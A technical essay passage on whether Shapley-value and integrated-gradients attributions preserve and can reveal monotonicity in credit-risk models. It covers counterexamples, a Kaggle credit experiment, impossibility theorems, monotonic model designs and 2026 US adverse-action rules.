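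$$\sqrt2 - \frac{1+\sqrt2+\sqrt3}{3} \approx 0.032 \quad\text{in the first model,}\qquad 2 - 2 = 0 \quad\text{in the second.}$$

The steeper model raises the explicand's term by 0.586 but the average by 0.618. The difference between the models, $x_1 - \sqrt{x_1}$, rises with feature 1, but its value at the explicand is below its average, so the sign guarantee in Chen and Gao's derivation fails.

Because the features are independent, random-baseline Shapley gives the same results, even though it preserves demand monotonicity. Against baselines of 1, 2 and 3, feature 1's attributions are 0.41, 0 and −0.32 in the first model and 1, 0 and −1 in the second. The steeper second model raises the positive attribution by 0.59 but lowers the negative one by 0.68. With random baselines, the slope condition guarantees a higher attribution only if the explicand's value is at least as high as every background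 value.

When features are correlated, conditional Shapley also violates generalized dummy. For the model $x_2^2$ and the rare row (5, 5), each feature got 11.25. If we leave the unused feature 1 out of the calculation, feature 2 gets 22.5. Conditional Shapley is still linear as long as the list of features stays the same. Sundararajan and Najmi present a version of this example as a failure of linearity, but the apparent failure arises because they change the list between models.

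### Different features in different models

We might also want to compare missed payments in one lender's model with credit applications in another's. Chen and Guo consider a rule for this, which they call symmetric monotonicity. If feature 1 adds at least as much in $f$ as feature 2 adds in $g$, each measured with the other feature at its baseline, then feature 1's attribution in $f$ should be at least as large as feature 2's in $g$.

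BShap does not satisfy this rule. Let $f = x_1$ and $g = 0.9x_2 + 10x_1x_2$, with both features going from 0 to 1. On its own, feature 1 adds 1 to $f$ and feature 2 adds 0.9 to $g$. But feature 2 adds 10.9 to $g$ when feature 1 is already 1. Its attribution in $g$ is therefore 5.9, while feature 1's attribution in $f$ is 1.

The rule is unreasonable because it doesn't account for what happens when both features are present. In *Explaining Risks*, Chen shows that a similar rule for financial risk contradicts efficiency and dummy. Take two uncorrelated shares whose returns each have a standard deviation of 10. Each share must get a risk attribution of 10 when held alone. The rule would then also give each share 10 in a portfolio containing both, for a total of 20, but the portfolio's standard deviation is 14.1.

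We can sometimes compare different features across models directly, so Chen and Guo's conclusion that we can't seems too pessimistic. If feature 1 also adds at least as much in $f$ as feature 2 adds in $g$ when the other feature is present, for every setting of the remaining features, then BShap attributes at least as much to feature 1 in $f$ as to feature 2 in $g$. We can prove this by swapping the names of features 1 and 2 in the game for $g$, which also swaps their Shapley values, and then applying strong monotonicity. In the example, the extra condition fails because feature 1 adds only 1 in $f$ when the other feature is present, while feature 2 adds 10.9 in $g$.

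### Young's result for Aumann–Shapley pricing

Lundstrom and Razaviyayn's *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) credits Young with a separate result, also from 1985, in *Producer Incentives in Cost Allocation*. That result uses a different form of symmetric monotonicity to characterise Aumann–Shapley pricing, the cost-sharing counterpart of IG.

Their version for models compares slopes at the same points and attributions per unit. If the slope of $f$ in feature $i$ is never greater than the slope of $g$ in feature $j$ between the baseline and the explicand, then

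$$\frac{A_i(f)}{x_i - x'_i} \le \frac{A_j(g)}{x_j - x'_j},$$

where $A$ stands for the attributions. A feature that stays at its baseline must get zero. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn prove that, for smooth models with convergent power series, IG is the only method that combines this with efficiency, linearity and dummy. For neural networks with kinks, they add non-decreasing positivity or replace the slopes with small differences in output.

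The function $f = x_1x_2^2$, with both features going from 0 to 1, illustrates the central step of their proof. The slope of $f$ in feature 1 is $x_2^2$, which is also the slope of $g = x_2^3/3$ in feature 2, so the condition requires the two attributions to be equal. Since $g$ uses only feature 2, efficiency and dummy give that feature the whole output, 1/3. Feature 1 must therefore also get 1/3 in $f$, leaving 2/3 for feature 2, and these are IG's attributions. BShap violates the condition because it gives feature 1 1/2 in $f$.

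Young's condition gives dominance per unit for one feature across two models. It also gives the order per unit between two features in the same model, which Chen wanted for long and short payment delays.

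## Can attributions show whether a credit model is monotonic?

Attributions can sometimes prove that a model is not monotonic, but with a fixed baseline they can't prove that it is. BShap guarantees that a monotonic model's attributions behave in certain ways, but the attributions of a model that is not monotonic may behave in the same ways. A lender who wants to know whether a model is monotonic is better off testing the model itself, which also takes less computation.

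### From the attributions back to the model

The inference from attributions to model does work if we can vary the baseline. Suppose a feature's attribution never falls as the feature rises, for any explicand and any baseline. Choose a baseline that matches the explicand in every other feature, and write $r$ for those shared values. Every hybrid then contains $r$, so the attribution is

$$\phi_i = f(x_i, r) - f(x'_i, r).$$

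The second term doesn't depend on $x_i$, so if the attribution never falls as $x_i$ rises, the output can't fall either. Since $r$ can be anything, the model is individually monotonic in feature $i$. The argument also works for integrated gradients and any other efficient method that gives zero to unchanged features.

However, this doesn't make attributions useful as a test. With such a baseline, the attribution is just the difference between two model outputs, so we might as well compare the outputs directly.

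The inference fails when lenders compare many applicants with one baseline, as they usually do. Suppose a risk score is $x_1(2 - 3x_2)$, where $x_1$ counts missed payments and $x_2$ is the share of the credit limit in use, from 0 to 1. The baseline is (0, 0). For an applicant at (1, 1), changing missed payments from 0 to 1 adds 2 to the score if it is done first and −1 if it is done second, so the attribution to missed payments is the average, +0.5. But a second missed payment would lower this applicant's score from −1 to −2.

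Testing more applicants wouldn't reveal the fault. The attribution for missed payments is $x_1(2 - 1.5x_2)$, which is positive and rises with missed payments for every applicant who has any, but the score falls with missed payments for everyone who uses more than two thirds of their limit. Integrated gradients (IG) gives the same attributions here, so it doesn't reveal the fault either.

### An experiment on credit data

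Chen found a fault of this kind in a neural network trained on Give Me Some Credit, a public Kaggle data set. The network predicts whether a borrower will fall at least 90 days behind on a payment. Its nine features are three counts of late payments (30–59 days, 60–89 days, and 90 days or more), credit utilization, the ratio of debt payments to income, monthly income, and the numbers of open loans, mortgages and dependents. Chen removed age to avoid discrimination, dropped borrowers with missing data and capped each late-payment count at four.

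The network had one hidden layer of ten neurons and no monotonicity constraints. Chen compared it with a monotonic model that sums seven functions, one for the three late-payment counts together and one for each other feature. This model had constraints only on the late-payment counts. Both models had an AUC of about 80%, so neither was preferable on accuracy.

Chen explained the network's prediction for a borrower with three payments at least 90 days late, one 60–89 days late and one 30–59 days late. The baseline was zero for every feature, including income. BShap and IG gave broadly similar attributions, which were positive for all three late-payment counts.

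Chen then added one more delay of 30–59 days. The predicted probability of default fell by 0.015, so the network was not monotonic. IG's attribution for these delays fell as well, but BShap's rose.

The Shapley weights explain how BShap attributions could fail to reveal the fault. Neither this borrower nor the baseline has any mortgages, so only eight features switch. Besides the delay feature, the other seven can be in 128 combinations. The borrower's actual record is one of these, with a weight of 1/8. If the attributions are in units of probability, the drop of 0.015 lowered the attribution for the extra delay by only about 0.002. Increases in the other combinations, most of which don't describe any particular person, outweighed the drop.

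The network also ranked delays incorrectly by severity. Under IG, the attribution per delay was lower for payments at least 90 days late than for the payment 60–89 days late. IG always preserves the correct order in a model with strong pairwise monotonicity, so the network must lack that property. Chen concludes that nobody should use the network for a prediction like this one. BShap showed a similar pattern, but that doesn't prove the network lacks the property, because BShap also reversed the order for one borrower in the constrained model.

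### Which warning signs prove a fault

A warning sign proves a fault only if it can't occur in a model that has the required property. The table assumes exact attributions, an unchanged baseline and features at or above their baselines. The third and fourth rows apply to models that should have strong pairwise monotonicity.

| Warning sign | Proof of a fault with BShap? | Proof of a fault with IG? |
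|---|---|---|
| A feature that should only raise risk has a negative attribution | yes | yes |
| Its attribution falls when only that feature rises | yes | no |
| The more important of two features has the lower attribution per unit | no | yes |
| The more important feature has moved at least as far from its baseline but has the lower total attribution | yes | yes |

BShap offers another test. If a model is monotonic in a feature and that feature increases, no other feature's BShap attribution can rise by more than that feature's attribution. So if a borrower misses another payment and the attribution for income rises by more than the attribution for missed payments, the model is not monotonic in missed payments.

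In Chen's experiment, IG's attribution fell and the model did have a fault, but the attribution can also fall for a sound model, so treating a fall as proof of a fault would mean rejecting some sound models.

Even a valid proof may give little information about where the fault is. IG's reversed order shows that the slopes are in the wrong order somewhere on the line from the baseline to the borrower. That line starts at a person with no income and passes through fractional numbers of late payments. The network could, in principle, rank delays correctly for every whole-number record and still fail this test. The drop of 0.015 is more worrying in practice because it concerns a record that a borrower could have.

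Approximation can also cause false alarms. Chen notes that software usually estimates IG from 20 to 300 points on the line, so a narrow reversal is worth recalculating with more points. BShap estimates from sampled coalitions need the same caution.

### What the impossibility theorems rule out

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves a more general negative result about methods that are both efficient and linear, such as BShap and IG. Someone who sees only these methods' attributions for one input may do no better than random guessing at how the model behaves near that input, such as whether raising a feature would raise the output.

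Three simple models of missed payments illustrate the argument. In each, the applicant has missed three payments, the baseline is zero missed payments, and we want to know how a fourth would change the model's output.

| Model | Score with none | Score with three | Score with four | Attribution at three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 6 | 7 | 6 |
| B | 0 | 6 | 5 | 6 |
| C | 8 | 6 | 7 | −2 |

Models A and B have the same attribution, but a fourth missed payment raises the score in A and lowers it in B. A fourth missed payment has the same effect on the score in A and C, even though their attributions have opposite signs. The attribution depends on the score at the baseline, which may be unrelated to how the model behaves near the applicant.

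The theorem makes this precise for any two local patterns someone might want to tell apart. A test's worst-case performance is given by its lowest probability of being right among all models with one pattern and its lowest among all models with the other. These two probabilities add up to at most 1, the same total a coin toss achieves.

The proof needs two assumptions. First, the feature varies continuously around the explicand, and at least some of the baseline data lie outside the neighbourhood in question. (Bilodeau and colleagues say the result extends to discrete features with more than a few values.) Second, the class of possible models is rich enough that, for any local pattern, it contains models that follow the pattern near the explicand and consist of two linear pieces elsewhere, joined so that the attribution can take any value. Moderately sized neural networks satisfy the second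 assumption.

A class of monotonic models excludes B and C, so the theorem doesn't conflict with BShap's guarantees. If we already know that the model is monotonic, we know without an attribution that a fourth missed payment can't lower the score.

The worst-case standard also ignores whether a rejection proves that a model is faulty. Consider the rule "reject the model if missed payments have a negative attribution when they are above their baseline". A rejection under this rule proves that the model is faulty, because the rule never rejects a monotonic model. But the rule also never rejects some faulty models, so its two worst-case probabilities are 1 and 0, the same as for a rule that never rejects anything.

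Such problems can be common even in simple models. Bilodeau and colleagues consider $ax^n - x$, with $a$ drawn from a standard normal distribution and an explicand of 1. They state that the attribution and the local slope have opposite signs at least a quarter of the time if the baseline average of $x^n$ is between 1/2 and 1. The printed condition is too weak. With $n = 2$ and a single baseline of 0.8, the average is 0.64. The signs then differ only when $a$ is between 0.5 and about 0.56, which happens about 2% of the time. The result does hold if the baseline values average zero. As a single baseline approaches the explicand, the attribution becomes more likely to have the same sign as the local slope.

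Their experiments used eight standard tabular and image data sets. They trained ten networks on each and took 20 test inputs. To see whether raising a feature increased the output, they varied it by up to 10% of its range in each direction. They then tried to predict the answer from the feature's attribution. SHAP and IG did little better than guessing. On simple tabular data, methods that use only the model's behaviour near the input, such as its gradient, could do better. The networks were ordinary ones, so the results are a reason for caution when auditing unconstrained models, but little evidence about explaining monotonic ones.

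### Checking the model directly

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the question precisely, then running the model many times to answer it. For Chen's borrower, two runs, one before the extra delay and one after, were enough to reveal the fault. Computing exact BShap values for the same borrower takes 256 runs, and those values did not reveal it.

A lender can repeat this for every applicant on file, adding one late payment at a time and recording the largest fall in predicted risk. To check pairwise monotonicity, the lender can add a long delay to one copy of each record and a short delay to another, then compare the predictions. Any violation is a real fault, and the record that produced it shows where the fault is. Finding none doesn't prove that the model is monotonic, because future applicants may have different records.

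*How to address monotonicity for model risk management?* gives an example in which the existing data can't reveal the problem. No customer on file has both a long and a short delay. An additive model fits everyone exactly:

| Record | True risk | Model's prediction |
|---|---|---|
| one short delay | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| two short delays | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| one long delay | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| two long delays | 0.40 | 0.40 |
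| one of each (not in the data) | 0.35 | 0.50 |

The model would assign a higher risk to someone with one delay of each kind than to someone with two long delays. Comparing the last two rows directly shows this, but attributions for the existing customers wouldn't, since with a baseline of no delays they are just the correct risks in the table.

For a smooth model, the same paper replaces these comparisons with conditions on slopes. For example, individual monotonicity requires that the smallest partial derivative with respect to the feature, over all possible inputs, is not negative. That minimum is hard to find when there are many features.

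The structure of the model can make a complete check easy. In Chen's monotonic model, the three late-payment counts have their own function and each runs from 0 to 4, so there are only 125 combinations. A lender needs 300 comparisons between neighbouring combinations to prove individual monotonicity for every possible record. Another 160 comparisons, each moving one delay to the next category, prove that longer delays always count for at least as much as shorter ones. The other six features can be ignored because they contribute the same amount to both sides of each comparison.

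### Building monotonicity in

Chen concludes that explanations can help with debugging but can't be relied on entirely, so it is better to start with a monotonic model. One way to get one is to add a penalty during training. *How to address monotonicity for model risk management?* defines this penalty by squaring every slope that has the wrong sign and adding up the squares over the whole input space. If the total is exactly zero, the model is monotonic, but a computer can only sample that space, so the trained model still needs checking. Nair and colleagues trained the network, checked it for monotonicity, and each time the check failed, increased the penalty and trained it again.

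Other designs make violations impossible. The simplest is a neural network whose weights can't be negative on any route from a monotonic feature to the output. If each neuron's output also rises with its input, the chain rule makes every slope in that feature a sum of non-negative products. But with the common ReLU neuron, which outputs zero for negative inputs and leaves positive inputs unchanged, non-negative weights after the first layer mean that curves can only bend upwards. The score therefore couldn't level off as late payments accumulate, although the final conversion to a probability would still flatten it near 1.

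*Robust and Provably Monotonic Networks* avoids this by limiting how steeply the network's output can fall, then adding a term that rises at least as steeply. Sundararajan and Najmi used the same method to turn a model into a cost function. In boosted trees, each split on a constrained feature must give the side with higher feature values a prediction at least as high as the other side's, and the software prevents later splits from reversing that order. A sum of such trees is also monotonic.

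Most tree software offers only individual monotonicity, but a lender can use it to get strong pairwise monotonicity too. The lender trains the model on the total number of delays and the number of long ones, and constrains it to be non-decreasing in both. Call this model $g$. In terms of the original counts of long delays $x_1$ and short delays $x_2$, the model is $f(x_1, x_2) = g(x_1 + x_2,\; x_1)$, so

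$$f(x_1 + c,\; x_2) = g(x_1 + x_2 + c,\; x_1 + c) \ge g(x_1 + x_2 + c,\; x_1) = f(x_1,\; x_2 + c).$$

Adding long delays therefore always raises the score at least as much as adding the same number of short ones. The lender can still calculate BShap by switching the original counts, which avoids the impossible records that switching the recoded features separately would create.

### Giving reasons for a refusal

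BShap works well with monotonic models when a lender has to explain a refusal, because the constraints determine the signs of the attributions. Nair and colleagues made their network monotonic in six of its ten features, including credit history and accounts past due. If a declined applicant is worse than the reference on one of these, that feature's attribution can't have the wrong sign. With an unconstrained model, missed payments might appear to count in the applicant's favour, and the lender would have no good way to explain that.

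One simulated applicant had four accounts that were at least 30 days overdue in the past year. The applicant's predicted default probability was 85.8%, compared with 1.6% for the reference record. The table divides this gap, measured in log-odds, first by adding up the attributions of separate features and then by switching related features together.

| Related features | Sum of separate attributions | Attribution as a group |
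|---|---|---|
| accounts and amounts past due (three features) | 4.55 | 4.48 |
| length of credit history (one feature) | 1.57 | 1.79 |
| balances (two features) | −0.17 | −0.33 |
| credit utilization (two features) | −0.03 | −0.02 |
| credit inquiries (two features) | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Grouping makes the reasons easier to state, because three of the four largest separate attributions concern overdue payments and a list of four reasons would be largely repetitive. The attribution for balances is negative even though this applicant owes much more than the reference. This isn't evidence of a fault, since Nair and colleagues did not constrain the model to treat debt as a risk, but the lender should be ready to explain it.

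The guarantee about signs applies only to features on which the applicant is at least as risky as the reference. Nair and colleagues report that lenders commonly choose a reference with values at or near the best possible. They suggest that percentiles such as the median are more reasonable, and use the 75th percentile in their example. They don't mention one advantage of the common choice, which is that if the reference has the best possible value of every constrained feature, no applicant can get a favourable attribution for any of them. With a median reference, some features will count in a declined applicant's favour. This is correct, but the lender must leave those features out of the list of reasons.

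They also consider using the nearest point at which the applicant would have been accepted. This would tell applicants the smallest change they need to make, but the reference would differ between applicants, and the boundary between acceptance and refusal is an estimate.

Nair and colleagues also want risk to change continuously. In a tree model, two nearly identical applicants on either side of a jump in predicted risk can get different decisions, and monotonicity doesn't prevent this. The objection is stronger for income than for the number of late payments, which is always whole.

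### US rules in 2026

Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, does not prescribe how to calculate the reasons for refusing credit. As Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *CFPB Calls for Increased Specificity and Accuracy on Reasons for Credit Denials* (2023) explains, the statement of reasons must be specific, give the principal reasons and "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored by a creditor". BShap fits this wording fairly well. It gives zero to any feature the model doesn't use, whereas conditional Shapley could list an unused feature among the reasons. A creditor can also rank features by their total BShap attributions to choose the principal reasons.

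The federal Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) had issued guidance on applying the rule to AI. *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) covered decisions based on complex algorithms, and *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2024) covered the proper use of the CFPB's sample forms. According to the American Bar Association's *Adverse Action Notice Compliance Considerations for Creditors That Use AI*, the CFPB told lenders in the second circular not to rely on the sample reasons if these did not match the real ones.

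The CFPB withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025 (*Withdrawn Guidance*), but this did not repeal Regulation B, which they interpreted. The National Consumer Law Center (NCLC) notes that the CFPB withdrew 67 documents in the same notice without questioning the content of any of them. The CFPB amended Regulation B itself in 2026. Goodwin Procter's *CFPB Finalizes Rule To Scale Back ECOA Protections* (2026) describes changes to liability for disparate impact, special purpose credit programs and deadlines for small-business lending rules.

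The CFPB may also have issued new guidance. Liput (2026) writes in *CFPB Issues AI Underwriting Guidance On Adverse Action Notices* that Circular 2026-03, issued on 5 May 2026, again holds lenders responsible for giving specific and accurate reasons when they use machine learning. A trade column is weak evidence for a federal circular, and Liput runs a company that sells risk-management tools to lenders, so a lender should look for the original before citing it.

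The Fair Credit Reporting Act separately requires lenders to tell applicants which company supplied a consumer report that contributed to their refusal, according to PYMNTS's *Fed's AI Warning Puts Banks' Credit Denials Under Scrutiny* (2026). An attribution can help show whether data from the report mattered, but the model's features may combine several sources, so the lender must also track where each value came from.

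Colorado will go further from 1 January 2027. Crosman (2026) reports in *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks* that banks will have to disclose their use of AI, show customers all the data it used to deny a loan and give them a way to correct mistakes. The state has since adopted rules that also cover loan servicing and debt collection, according to PYMNTS's *Colorado's AI Rules Reach Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (2026). Demand monotonicity is useful when customers make such corrections. If an applicant gets a wrongly recorded missed payment removed and the lender recalculates the explanation with the same monotonic model and baseline, the BShap attribution for missed payments can't go up, but the IG attribution could.
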